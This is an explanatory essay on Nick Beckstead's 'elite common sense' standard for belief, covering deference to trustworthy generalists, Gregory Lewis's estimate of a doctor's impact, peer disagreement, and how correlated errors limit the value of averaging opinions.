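# Elite common sense: deferring to well-informed generalists when a question has no experts

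## What is elite common sense, and which questions is it meant for?

Elite common sense is a standard for deciding what to believe. The philosopher Nick Beckstead set it out in *Common sense as a prior* (2013), a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning. Someone who uses the standard works out what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate, then starts from that belief instead of a personal first impression. Beckstead defines elite common sense as an impartial combination of the reasoning standards these people use when they want to get something right, so the term refers more to how they reason than to what they think.

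Elite common sense is useful mainly when a question has no experts. On most questions, people don't need it, or at least don't notice using it. Someone who wants to know whether a drug works asks the people who test drugs, as any sensible friend would advise.

### How much good does a doctor do?

Gregory Lewis, a British doctor, ran into a question of this kind early in his career when he asked how many years of healthy life a doctor adds over a working lifetime. He was weighing the good he did on the wards against the good he could do by giving away much of his salary. He expected to find a large literature, because anyone who runs a health system would want the number, but he found "basically no work" on it, as he told Pablo Stafforini in *How can doctors do the most good?* He later remarked in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that he might be the world's leading expert on the subject,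 because no one else had looked into it.

He could work out the number himself, ask specialists in the closest field, or ask people with generally good judgment. In effect, he did some of each.

The nearest specialist was the epidemiologist John Bunker, who with Howard Frazier and Frederick Mosteller had added up the benefits of the most important medical treatments. Lewis explains their result in *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)*, written for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours. They credited medicine with about five years of a thirty-year gain in life expectancy, and with relieving another five years of poor health. Lewis converted this into disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count healthy years lost to early death or illness. He counted the five extra years at full value and the five relieved years at a quarter, which makes 6.25 DALYs averted per person, or 6,250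 per thousand people. Britain has about three doctors per thousand people, so each doctor averts roughly 2,100 DALYs in a career. Counting thirty DALYs as one life, each doctor saves about seventy lives.

But Bunker's team had asked what medicine as a whole achieves, while Lewis wanted to know what one more doctor achieves in a country that already has plenty. Nobody had a number for that, so he estimated one. In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, he plotted ill health against doctors per head for the world's countries and fitted a curve, which drops steeply where doctors are scarce and then runs almost flat. On this curve, going from 300 to 301 doctors per 100,000 people lowers the yearly burden of ill health by about 5 DALYs, or 200 over forty years, a tenth of the first figure. Rich countries have more doctors but are also healthier for other reasons, so he then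 ran a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, that included wealth, education, sanitation and inequality. The figure halved to about 100, and the effect was not statistically significant. Finally, he reduced the figure to account for the nurses and technicians who share the credit, and for the applicant who would otherwise have had his place at medical school. He ended with a guess of about one DALY a year, or perhaps forty in a career.

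That is a fall by a factor of about fifty, and much of it depends on Lewis's own judgment. He chose the quarter weight for poor health by eye and thinks anything from 0.1 to 0.5 is defensible, which would put the starting figure anywhere between about 1,800 and 2,500. Other people might fit a different curve, because there are only about 200 countries to draw data from, and wealth, schooling and the number of doctors all rise together in those data. Lewis is candid about this, and his argument that the figure should fall is convincing, but he had hardly anyone to correct him.

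Without any evidence, generally sensible people would probably have greatly overestimated how many lives a doctor saves. Lewis started out with a much rosier picture too, and he mentions the television dramas in which doctors save lives every episode. Sensible people would do better after seeing his evidence, part of which needs no statistics. Early in his training, a paediatrician told him that if the paediatrician hadn't been there to give a life-saving treatment, the doctor down the hall would have done exactly the same. The correction that cut the estimate by a factor of ten rests on essentially the same point. People with good judgment can see the force of that point and the reasons to distrust a regression on 200 countries, though they could not produce the number themselves.

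Lewis only imagined consulting such people. He asked himself whether many people at least as reasonable as he was would agree with him if they looked into the matter. He decided that an expert could probably do the analysis better and that reasonable people often doubt methods of this sort, so he became less confident than his own analysis alone would have made him. He was also somewhat reassured by researchers further from the question, who broadly agree that medicine played a minor part in the health gains of the last two centuries. Deaths from tuberculosis, for instance, had fallen by about 80% before doctors had an effective drug for it.

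### Questions that nobody owns

A question is unowned when no recognised field studies it with agreed methods and people look to no field for the answer. Such questions have a few practical signs. There is no training route. Nobody can take a degree in what one extra doctor is worth, and Lewis came to that question through a master's dissertation. There is no agreed method, so two competent people would begin in different places. There is also no feedback on answers, because nobody ever observes Britain with one doctor fewer and everything else the same. Lewis told Stafforini that he would be surprised if his figure, then 200 DALYs, was wrong by a factor of ten. His later guess is about a fifth of that, and he revised it entirely because of his own second thoughts.

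No single sign settles whether a question has experts. Historians seldom find out for certain whether their answers are right, yet they have training and methods and are clearly the experts on historical questions. The existence of a field with a suitable name is also weak evidence. Lewis points out that public health experts know a great deal about the harms of smoking but usually much less about those of nicotine, so an outsider who defers to them on nicotine may be relying on people who have barely studied it. He adds that a few specialists who do know can usually be found. He describes his own later subject, global biological catastrophes, as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that the people in it have not yet settled on shared ways of working. Whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is arguably another question without established experts.

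Elite common sense isn't meant for matters of taste or trivial facts. No profession studies which music helps Adam work, but Adam knows. Lewis estimates that the remaining questions without experts are a very small minority of the things he has opinions about. That sounds right, but it is less reassuring when one of those questions determines what someone does with their career.

A person could also decline to have a view, which is often wise but does not help much when someone has to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of Laksha, a doctor torn between surgery and medication for a patient. She can suspend judgment about which is better, but while she does, the patient goes without surgery. Beckstead makes a similar complaint about people who say they don't know whether better education or government today would improve the very distant future.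 They tend to act as if the effect were close to zero, which he regards as a strong and precise claim that most trustworthy people would reject.

### Beckstead's proposal

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A prior is the credence someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Deference means letting another person's judgment set or move one's own belief, apart from any arguments that person gives. The philosopher Thomas Kelly gives an everyday example in *Consensus Gentium* (2011). He thinks the recycling goes out tomorrow, sees that everyone else on the block has put their bins out this morning, and changes his mind without hearing any arguments.

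Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question when they are equally likely to get it right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's standard example is two students, Danny and Janice, who have compared maths homework for years. When their answers differed, each was right 40% of the time, and otherwise both were wrong. The next time they disagree, Danny has no reason to favour his own answer just because it is his. But he knows they are equally reliable only because somebody can check the homework. Nobody checks answers to a question with no experts, so people have no track record on it, and one has to judge their reliability by how they do at other things. The people in Beckstead's reference group, whose judgment one defers to, are those who show clear signs of general trustworthiness that many others would accept.

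He mainly recommends adopting the view that, as far as one can tell, "a broad coalition of trustworthy people" would reach if they wanted to be accurate and could see all of one's own evidence. In the doctor case, the condition about evidence means giving little weight to what such people would say off the top of their heads and much more to what they would say after seeing Lewis's curve. It also means that a person may disagree with nearly everyone in the group, provided that the others would change their minds if they knew what that person knows.

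Beckstead calls this a prior in two senses. First, someone with no unusual information about a question should start with the opinions the group already holds, and may move away from them as evidence comes in. Second, a complete prior fixes in advance how far every possible piece of evidence should shift a belief, and Beckstead wants those shifts to be ones the group would endorse too. He acknowledges that nobody can write down a complete prior, does no calculations with one, and thinks the framework is most useful as a way of thinking about the problem.

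The idea grew out of conversations with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jonah Sinick, who worked there for a time. Beckstead says that many of the ideas derive from Karnofsky's thinking, and that he developed them, made them more precise and added considerations for and against. Such a standard would be useful to people around a charity evaluator, because GiveWell's aim of doing as much good as possible with each dollar leads to comparisons that no discipline makes. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an account of its style of reasoning, begins with the difficulty of weighing bednets in sub-Saharan Africa against research on high-risk responses to climate change. Malaria researchers and climate scientists know their own subjects, but neither profession trains people to choose which of the two to fund.

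Beckstead proposed the standard as a way to take account of the spread of opinion on any subject, not only on questions without experts. Where a subject has good experts, following the standard means deferring to them, since trustworthy people would tell you to believe physicists about physics and doctors about medicine. He estimates that they would defer only partly to economists and psychologists, and less to sociologists and philosophers. The weaker the experts' standing, he writes, the more relevant it becomes to consider the elite common sense view of the question. That view is therefore most relevant to questions that have no putative experts at all.

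Beckstead used "elite common sense" to mean the common sense of generally trustworthy people, though at least one early reader took it to mean that of elite experts. He gave the practical reason that it is easier to find out how generally trustworthy people think than what all the world's specialists believe. Even identifying the specialists can be hard. In *Is my view contrarian?* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser first tried to define a contrarian view by comparison with the relevant experts, but he had trouble saying who they were and turned to a modified version of Beckstead's proposal.

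Beckstead names two similar views. Philosophers who hold "equal weight" views think that two people who disagree on a question, and are about equally competent on it, should adopt some impartial combination of their credences. Philosophical majoritarians think the average opinion of humanity is a better guide than one's own on most issues. Unlike the majoritarians, Beckstead looks to a select part of the population, and unlike either group, he cares more about how people reason than about the opinions they have reached so far. He also offers rough practical guidelines that he is willing to restrict where they work badly, whereas the equal-weight philosophers want a rule without exceptions.

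Much older writers had already given weight to respected opinion. Aristotle begins the *Topics*, in *The Complete Aristotle*, by separating demonstration, which starts from premises that are true and primary, from dialectical reasoning, which starts from *endoxa*, the opinions accepted by everyone, by the majority, or by the philosophers, including "the most notable and illustrious of them". In the next chapter he gives these opinions a use that suits questions that have no experts. No science can argue for its own first principles, since it has nothing earlier to argue from, so anyone who wants to examine those principles must start from what people generally accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic* describes two readings of the endoxa. Terence Irwin takes them to be the views of fairly reflective people after some reflection, which is close to Beckstead's idea,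 while the entry itself takes them to be premises that an opponent in debate is likely to concede, which makes them mainly material for debate. The argument for God's existence from common consent treats opinion as evidence, since it takes the fact that most of humanity believes in God as a reason to think God exists. Kelly finds this argument in Plato's *Laws* and later in Cicero, Calvin and Grotius. John Stuart Mill, one of its critics, allowed that people unfit to judge hard questions might follow mankind in general, or "the most eminent among the minds of the past", but he thought that a real thinker should instead weigh the reasons behind those opinions. Kelly replies that a thinker can weigh reasons badly, so even someone who has seen all of them learns something from what other people concluded.

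## What does the rule tell you to do?

Beckstead divides the rule into three steps. Someone with a question first tries to find out what trustworthy people believe about it. Then they identify the information and analysis they can add. Finally, they try to work out what trustworthy people would make of that material, and adopt a similar view.

A case from the comments under *Common sense as a prior* illustrates the steps. Many trustworthy people keep their savings in funds whose managers pick shares, while economists strongly prefer cheaper funds, such as index funds, which track the market. Someone who copied trustworthy investors would buy a managed fund. Someone who takes all three steps notices that many of those investors don't know what economists think, and asks what they would do if they knew. Beckstead thinks they would switch, as a few such people did when he explained the evidence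 to them. So the rule favours index funds, even though many members of the reference group own something else.

The first step is often quick, because most people have a rough sense of what others think. But they tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so Beckstead suggests asking friends or searching the internet. He would pay more attention to people's conclusions than to their reasons, since many people defend sound opinions badly.

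Beckstead has no settled method for combining the opinions of trustworthy people who disagree. He distrusts simple averages because they give cranks too much weight. He imagines a hundred equally good algorithms that estimate the value of a share. Ninety-nine put it at the market price and one puts it at a hundred times that, so the average is about twice the market price, which nobody should believe. A critic in the comments thought that Beckstead's wish to drop or discount outliers came from conformity, and proposed methods that keep the outlier but shrink its influence, such as the geometric mean, which here gives a price about 5% above the market. The critic also wanted people to investigate such outliers urgently, and Beckstead agreed.

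The second step is easy to do badly. One commenter described a case involving an economic policy that most well-educated people have never thought about. The commenter knows one theoretical argument for the policy and no counterarguments, explains it to a representative sample of these people, sees most of them become fairly confident, and adopts their view. Beckstead answered "Yes" when asked whether this was a good use of the method. That seems too quick. Lewis describes an argument against the minimum wage from introductory economics: an employer who has to pay a worker more than the work is worth will dismiss the worker, and both lose. A sample of graduates who heard only this would probably agree. Yet 38 American economists who were polled split about evenly on whether a higher minimum wage would cost low-skilled workers jobs, and overall they leaned in favour of raising it. They all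 know the introductory argument, so other considerations presumably affect their views too. Trustworthy people would want to hear what economists think before making up their minds, so anyone using the rule should find that out first.

### Starting opinion and weighing evidence

Someone who takes their starting opinion from elite common sense but updates it in their own way can end up with a very different answer from someone who follows elite common sense for both.

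Odds of 1:100 mean one chance that a claim is true for every hundred that it is false, or a credence of about 1%. To update on new evidence, you multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose trustworthy people give a claim odds of 1:100, and Nora then observes something she considers a hundred times more probable if the claim is true. Her new odds are 100:100, or a credence of 50%.

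Beckstead gives these figures as an example of a mistake. Nora took her starting point from the reference group but judged the evidence by her own standards. Trustworthy people might consider her observation only five times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. In that case the odds become 5:100, and her credence should be about 5%. A ratio of 100:1 also implies that such an observation would almost never occur if the claim were false, and the person struck by it may not be the best judge of that.

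Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, raised the objection that led to this example. He was comfortable with elite common sense as "a point of departure rather than an eternal edict", but he thought much of the post treated it as a verdict that evidence could not overturn. Beckstead agreed that he should have stressed the difference earlier. But he kept his main point, that a prior determines what counts as evidence for what, so anyone who adopts the elite prior also adopts the elite way of weighing evidence. He thought the strictness Yudkowsky disliked came mostly from one of Beckstead's own guidelines, testing a view by trying to convince a broad coalition of trustworthy people. He regards that guideline as less fundamental than reasoning by those people's standards.

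In Beckstead's reply, evidence still counts, but only as much as the reference group would think it should. If trustworthy people would misjudge some piece of evidence no matter how carefully they looked at it, someone who follows the rule will misjudge it too, which seems to be what worried Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky asked Beckstead to apply the rule to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Beckstead started from a poll of 33 physicists at a conference, 18% of whom had chosen many worlds. He then multiplied the odds by between 5 and 30, because he thought the arguments favoured many worlds and because people who impressed him tended to accept it. This gave him a probability of between 50% and 85%. Yudkowsky, who gave all the alternatives together less than 1%, was essentially happy with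 this, but he doubted that the post recommended it.

Beckstead was probably right to doubt it. His adjustments relied on his own sense of the arguments and on people he admired, so he did much the same as Nora. He partly noticed this, remarking that the people who impress him share his blind spots. He later added that he wasn't sure what the framework implied here and that it might leave him close to the physicists' spread of opinion. If the person who proposed the rule falls back on his own standards in a hard case, other people probably will too.

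### Passing the question on

Beckstead defines an expert, roughly, as anyone a broad group of trustworthy people would defer to on the question. Credentials matter only as far as they affect whether those people would defer. Brian Tomasik, another commenter, asked whether intellectual elites were really the people to consult about the best truck for collecting rubbish. Beckstead replied that if trustworthy people would defer to rubbish collectors about this, the rubbish collectors are the experts.

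Another commenter pointed out that we can learn from people both what they believe and whom they trust on the matter. Most people know little about lung disease and would send a friend to a doctor. The doctor knows more and would name a specialist, and the specialist could name the best people in the field. Following these referrals leads to people whom hardly anyone outside medicine could have named at the start.

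In the second step, a person can also draw on what they know about expert opinion. Beckstead gives the example of someone with unusually good information about economists' views on farm subsidies. If trustworthy people would accept that economists judge subsidies better than they themselves do, this person can reasonably disagree with what trustworthy people currently think. Beckstead counts this as relying on one's own opinion, because the person has decided who the experts are and what they think.

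The rule is harder to apply when experts exist but their opinion is out of reach. The programmer Wei Dai gave the example of BD+, a system meant to prevent the copying of Blu-ray discs. The Blu-ray companies paid a reputable cryptography firm several million dollars for it, and one analyst expected it to hold for ten years. It failed a month after the first protected discs came out. Dai suspects that most cryptographers privately thought such systems hopeless, while the consultants the companies spoke to had reasons not to say so. Beckstead answered that trustworthy people would defer to cryptographers if they knew what cryptographers thought. He said executives who didn't know should have gone with what well-educated generalists would say on the same information, and been very modest about it. He accepted that this would probably have given them the wrong answer.

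Yudkowsky said he would have asked Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, and wouldn't expect much from a poll of Ivy League graduates. Beckstead also suspects that trustworthy people would advise looking for expert opinion first, so the two disagree less than it seems. Getting expert opinion may be easier than executives think. One commenter who had emailed about thirty leading researchers in three unfamiliar fields reported that they tended to reply and keep up a conversation.

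### How it differs from similar rules

The programmer Hal Finney set out the majoritarian view in *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, and he would depart from the average opinion only for very strong reasons. He pictures opinions as a bell curve, with the truth some distance from the average. A person's own opinion is closer to the truth than the average is only if it lies on the same side of the average as the truth and less than twice as far from it. This is always true of less than half of the population. It is true of about 48% of people if the truth is one standard deviation from the average, and about 8% if the truth is a tenth of a standard deviation away.

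Finney warns that finding your own opinion sound is not a good enough reason to leave the majority, but he doesn't say who should judge whether a reason is good enough. Nora could easily decide that her observation was a good enough reason. Beckstead leaves that judgment to trustworthy people, or at least to her honest guess about how they would judge it. If she copied what trustworthy people think now, she would stay at 1%, even though they would move to 5% if they knew what she had seen.

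In an example from Lewis, Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of whether a tree is an oak. After they discuss one tree at length, Adam is 0.8 confident that it is an oak and Beatrice is 0.4 confident. The equal-weight philosophers would split the difference and have both move to 0.6. Beckstead worries about people applying this to whoever they happen to be talking to. Some meet a very intelligent advocate of a strange theory, remember that they should take disagreement seriously, and move a long way towards the theory. Beckstead thinks that taking disagreement seriously should make them give the theory less weight, because nearly all the other trustworthy people in the world also disagree with the advocate. A philosopher who believes in splitting the difference could accept this, as long as the people outside the conversation also count.

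Lewis goes further with strong modesty, the view that in virtually all cases one's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally reliable person. He presents Beckstead's proposal as the weaker view that people should hesitate to leave elite common sense without good reason. In Nora's case, though, the two rules give almost the same answer. Suppose 99 of her peers have seen her evidence and give the claim 5%, while she still gives it 50%. The average of all hundred is about 5.5%. When someone has evidence that experts haven't seen, Lewis would have them predict what experts would think after seeing it, then discount the prediction because people overrate their own discoveries. That is very close to Beckstead's third step.

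The larger differences are in whom to consult and how widely the rule applies. Lewis looks first for experts on the subject and would have little confidence in any answer if they disagree, whereas Beckstead starts with generalists and relies on them to identify the experts. Lewis also thinks his rule holds almost everywhere, while Beckstead expects his to work less well in some areas, such as those where people don't try very hard to be accurate.

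Luke Muehlhauser meant his version, in *Is my view contrarian?*, only as a test of whether a view is contrarian. He called his standard "mildly extrapolated elite opinion", partly because he thought the phrase "elite common sense" hid the need to extrapolate from what elites think now. The extrapolation is mild because it excludes what elites would think if they knew everything or could redesign their minds to reason better. He left open how to choose the trustworthy people, how to extrapolate their opinions and how to weight the results, and he suspected the method might be even harder to use than expert consensus.

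In practice, he doesn't seem to use it. He looks for an obvious and fairly trustworthy group of experts and compares his view with theirs. If he finds none, he stays very uncertain whether his view is contrarian and moves on to asking whether he has good reason to think it correct. So he sets his own method aside on the questions where Beckstead's rule matters most. Beckstead would probably say that a rough guess about what sensible people would think is better than none.

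### Keeping two credences

Following any of these rules can give a person a credence that differs a lot from their own impression. Lewis recommends keeping track of both. Adam can say that his own impression is that the tree is an oak with probability 0.8, but that all things considered he puts it at 0.6, because Beatrice is as good a judge as he is.

Reporting your own impression, rather than the view you reach after deferring, prevents people from counting the same opinion twice. Suppose Adam's credence is 0.8, and Beatrice moves from 0.4 to 0.6 after hearing it and reports only the new figure. Charlie, who is equally reliable, examines the tree and arrives at 0.4. He averages 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and gets 0.6. But half of Beatrice's figure came from Adam, so Adam's impression makes up half of Charlie's answer instead of a third. If Beatrice had reported her own impression, Charlie would have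 averaged 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, and got about 0.53. The error is small among three people, but Lewis warns that people in a large community could defer to each other until they all settled on a view that they ought to find implausible. He therefore suggests that people usually report the credence based on their own impression and keep the one they reach by deferring for private use.

The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines an independent impression as a belief formed without deference to the beliefs of others. According to its entry *Independent impression*, the idea probably began with a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias by Rolf Nelson, who regretted that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they take account of other people's. Finney took up the point in a 2008 post, and Lewis arrived at the same distinction independently in 2017.

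Keeping two credences also lets people keep investigating ideas they think are probably wrong. If everybody only deferred, nobody would find the mistakes in the common view. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own macroeconomic theories because the profession needs people to push in different directions. But Sumner thinks that anyone made dictator should carry out the policy most economists favour.

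Beckstead similarly advises people to keep separate track of their own impressions and of what elite common sense would make of their evidence, and to try to use elite common sense to guide decisions when the two conflict. A commenter on *Ingroup deference*, a post on the EA Forum, rejects the idea that the credence that includes deference is the right one, and thinks that people should very rarely use it to decide what to do. Another participant had pointed out that someone can act on a long shot while judging its odds correctly. That seems the better view, at least when little would be lost by failing. Beckstead says of Facebook that nobody needed to be confident it would succeed for it to be worth trying.

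## Why trust generalists over your own reasoning?

Someone who keeps two credences needs a reason to think that the one shaped by other people is more accurate. Beckstead gives several in *Common sense as a prior*, though he calls most of them weak arguments. Lewis adds an argument from symmetry, which he thinks holds almost everywhere. Some of these arguments are much weaker on questions without experts.

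### More reliable than whom?

Beckstead accepts the common objection that elites get things wrong. He claims only that elite common sense is more trustworthy than the personal standards of the vast majority of individuals. Suppose the financial crisis of 2008 showed that people are much worse than we thought at pricing derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. That would give an amateur no reason to trust his own prices over the market's unless he could show that he is less prone to the mistake. Beckstead also parodies someone who gives other people's views less weight because people are bad at philosophy, then quietly gives more weight to his own hunches.

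Comparing generalists' reasoning with your own requires evidence about both, though, and questions without experts supply little of it. Beckstead ran a small test on Quora, a website where people answer each other's questions. He predicted that, wherever he had no inside information, he would prefer the answer elite common sense would give over his own. He looked at three questions, skipping one that was a matter of taste, and found that he did. But he was the only judge, and he could prefer an answer that was wrong.

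He also argues that, without special evidence, nobody has a compelling reason to favour their own standards over other people's. That seems right as a default, but it only helps us decide whose answer to prefer, not how confident to be in it. If generalists do slightly better than chance on some question and Nora does no better than chance, she should prefer their answer but have little confidence in it.

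### Adam, Beatrice and an outsider

Adam and Beatrice, the equally good judges of trees, ended their discussion with credences of 0.8 and 0.4 that a tree was an oak. Lewis brings in Oliver, who knows only these two credences and that the judges are equally reliable. Oliver has no reason to favour either judge, so his credence is 0.6.

Lewis then imagines the same disagreement over ten thousand trees. One common way to score a credence is to square its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the tree is an oak and 0 if it isn't, so lower scores are better. If 60% of the trees are oaks, Adam and Beatrice both average 0.28 and Oliver averages 0.24. If 80% are oaks, Adam beats Oliver, but Beatrice does much worse than either. Whatever the share of oaks, Oliver's score is 0.04 lower than the average of Adam's and Beatrice's. So anyone who picks Adam or Beatrice without knowing which is better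 should expect a worse score than Oliver's.

Lewis argues that Adam is in this position too. Adam has reasons that Oliver lacks, such as the shape of the leaves, but his 0.8 already reflects them, so he would count them twice if he also used them to favour his own figure. He may think Beatrice is missing the point about the leaves, but she thinks he makes too much of them, and neither is more likely to be right.

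Lewis admits that simple averaging is not exactly right, and borrows an example from Finney. Two coins are hidden, and two people each see a different one. Each sees heads and reports a probability of 1/2 that both are heads. The average is 1/2, but once they hear each other's reports, both people should be certain that both coins are heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero. Averaging fails here because the two people have different evidence, and each can work out what the other saw.

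As Justin (2025) explains in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, the philosopher David Enoch argues that people can only reason from their own beliefs, so someone who disagrees with a peer may take the disagreement as a sign that the peer is less reliable. The philosopher Adam Elga had already raised a difficulty for this argument, which Justin illustrates with two equally good copy-editors who check a long series of articles and never learn the true number of mistakes. If one of them is 70% confident of being right each time they disagree, then after a hundred disagreements she will expect to have been right in about seventy. She will conclude that she is the better editor, though nobody has checked anything. Enoch accepts this result because he thinks that refusing to trust ourselves beyond our track record leads to scepticism about everything. Justin replies that people can generally trust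 their own judgment and still take a disagreement as a sign that somebody has made a mistake. On a question with no experts, where nobody ever checks the answers, the overconfident editor would never find out that she was no better than her colleague.

Kelly has a better counterexample. In Justin's adaptation, Rory hears Max, a colleague whose knowledge of history she respects, say that the Black Death never happened. She shouldn't move halfway towards his view. David Christensen, who defends giving weight to peers, replies that she can discount Max without relying on her own view of the matter, because such an odd claim suggests that he is joking or has lost a bet. Either way, the symmetry argument fails when one side's evidence is overwhelming. That exception rarely applies to questions with no experts, where overwhelming evidence is scarce.

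### Do errors cancel out?

Lewis compares deferring to an expert with reading an atomic clock instead of a sundial. A question with no experts has no atomic clock, so the case for generalists depends on many sundials being better than one, which they often are. When people guess how many sweets are in a jar, the average is usually closer than nearly all the individual guesses. If the guesses scatter around the truth and the errors are independent, the typical error of the average is the typical individual error divided by the square root of the number of people. With ten people, that is about a third of the individual error, and with a hundred it is a tenth.

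People who went to the same schools and read the same newspapers don't make independent errors. Let s² be the variance of one person's error, which is its average squared size if errors centre on zero. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The variance of the average of n judgments is then

s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

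Averaging many people's judgments removes the mistakes peculiar to each person but leaves the ones they share. If each judge's error has variance s² and any two judges' errors have correlation r, the average of n judgments has variance rs² + (1 − r)s²/n. As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but the first stays. With independent errors the variance would be s²/n, so the average of n correlated judgments is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a hundred judges and a correlation of 0.3, that is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

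| Correlation between errors | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | 1,000 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that adding sources soon stops helping when their errors are correlated. Discussion among the sources can make this worse. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober et al., 2014), people who see each other's predictions make more similar ones, and the crowd can become less accurate.

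Measuring r, the correlation between judges' errors, requires knowing the answers, so nobody can measure it for elites on a question that has no experts. Researchers can measure it for panels of language models that judge items with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. People may do better or worse, but their unanimity can mislead in the same way.

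So the group's variety matters more than its size. Suppose the hundred people came from ten different backgrounds, with errors correlated at 0.3 within each background and unrelated between backgrounds. They would be worth 27 independent judges instead of 3.3. This supports Beckstead's preference for a broad coalition over the people who happen to impress him.

Even the narrow hundred together do better than a single member, with a typical error about 55% as large. An outsider should perhaps defer less. If Nora is as reliable as each of them and her errors are unrelated to theirs, the best combination gives her own judgment a weight of about 23%. Strong modesty would give it one part in 101 if it ignored the correlation among the hundred's errors. Lewis allows for shared errors when he discusses belief in God, so he could accept the higher figure. But Nora would need a reason to think her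 mistakes were unrelated to everyone else's, and most people who feel like outsiders grew up with much the same schools and newspapers as everyone else.

### Customs that work for unknown reasons

Beckstead points out that a small group of very clever people without any culture would have little advantage over other animals. Human abilities come mostly from knowledge and practices that no individual could have worked out alone. People tend to copy useful practices, sometimes without knowing why they work.

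His most striking example comes from Java. He heard it from Spencer Greenberg, who had read it in the book *Scientists Greater than Einstein*. Villagers treated children's night blindness by dropping the juice of lightly roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. A researcher named Sommer and his colleagues were puzzled that this could help, so they went to watch. They saw that the villagers then fed the rest of the liver to the child, though nobody considered this part of the treatment. A lack of vitamin A causes this kind of blindness, and *Xerophthalmia in Picky Eater Children* lists liver among the foods richest in it. A visitor who found the villagers' explanation absurd and persuaded them to stop would have harmed the children.

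Other folk remedies for the eyes do serious damage, even when they are common. The review *Childhood vision impairment and blindness in West Africa* covers four studies in which harmful traditional eye medicines accounted for blindness in 4.8% to 25.1% of the patients assessed. Some of these medicines are herbal preparations that people put straight into the eye. One commenter on Beckstead's post argued that beliefs can also be common without being true. Religions have features that help them spread whether or not they are true, and most trusted scientists in Stalin's Russia accepted Lysenko's false theory of heredity because those who didn't were dead or silenced.

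This argument also supports practices better than it supports beliefs. The villagers were right to carry on with the ritual but wrong about how it worked. Beckstead's other example, bedtime prayer, is similar. He thinks people benefit from listing what they are grateful for and reflecting on the day's mistakes, whatever they believe about God, and he has replaced prayer with a routine of his own. But someone who wants a credence on a question with no experts needs a belief, and there is often no practice to copy.

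The investor Ray Dalio said that he never cared much about other people's conclusions, only about the reasoning behind them. Beckstead suspects that this approach suits someone of Dalio's ability, who mostly argues with very able people. He worries that others who take it will miss the merit in arguments made in a style unlike their own.

### Who is trying to be right?

Beckstead also thinks that incentives improve common opinion. People suffer for holding foolish beliefs about their work, and even when nothing practical is at stake, they lose some standing by saying foolish things. He expects them to try hardest when accuracy serves their present interests, such as doing their jobs properly, keeping their families happy or impressing their friends, and to try less in politics, religion and philosophy. He concedes that they may also try less when the rewards and risks are very far off.

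That concession covers many of the questions where his rule matters most. For example, nobody will lose a job for being wrong about whether better schools today would improve the very distant future. Social rewards go mainly to people who sound sensible, which tends to mean saying what their colleagues say. So people put in less effort, and their errors probably become more alike.

Beckstead argues that someone who says others aren't trying needs good evidence that he is trying himself, ideally evidence that would convince a broad group of trustworthy people. This demand is fair, because a lone thinker gets no more feedback on distant questions than anyone else. But some people can meet it. If Nora has spent a year on a question that the reference group has considered for ten minutes, others can see that she has tried harder.

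His further reply is less convincing. He argues that people's unwillingness to think carefully about a subject is evidence that careful thought about it isn't useful, so the rule mostly fails where good reasoning is relatively unimportant. But this argument relies on the idea that people pursue accuracy when it is in their present interests. A decision can matter enormously to people who aren't born yet, and a lack of careful thought about it may show only that nobody alive stands to gain.

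On distant questions, averaging generalists' views still cancels some of their errors, though not the ones they share. Generalists may also carry over good judgment they learned on questions where they got feedback, though nobody knows how much. This makes their view a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't justify holding that view firmly against someone who has visibly studied the question in depth.

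### Using what you know about yourself

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that people should treat themselves as one more judge in a crowd. He thinks a good reasoner uses everything they know, including what they know about their own reasoning. Because he has studied probability theory and the research on common biases, and has practised techniques for avoiding them, he wants to ask how reliable people with that training are. He thinks modest people instead ask how reliable people are who, like every crackpot, believe their own methods are good.

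He calls the underlying principle Rule M. Under it, anyone in a broad class of people who all believe they reason well should assume they are as fallible as the average member. They cannot appeal to any detail that sets them apart, because the others would also claim to be different.

People are asleep for about a third of the time, and dreamers often think they are awake. Yudkowsky argues that someone who relied only on the fact that they think they are awake would therefore have to put the probability that they are dreaming at about 33%. By the same reasoning, the first machine to be vastly more intelligent than humans would have to conclude that it was a patient in a psychiatric hospital, since everyone who has believed this about themselves so far has been wrong. He says that people who are awake can tell that they are, even though dreamers can't tell that they are dreaming, so a method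 can be sound for those who use it well even if others would misuse it.

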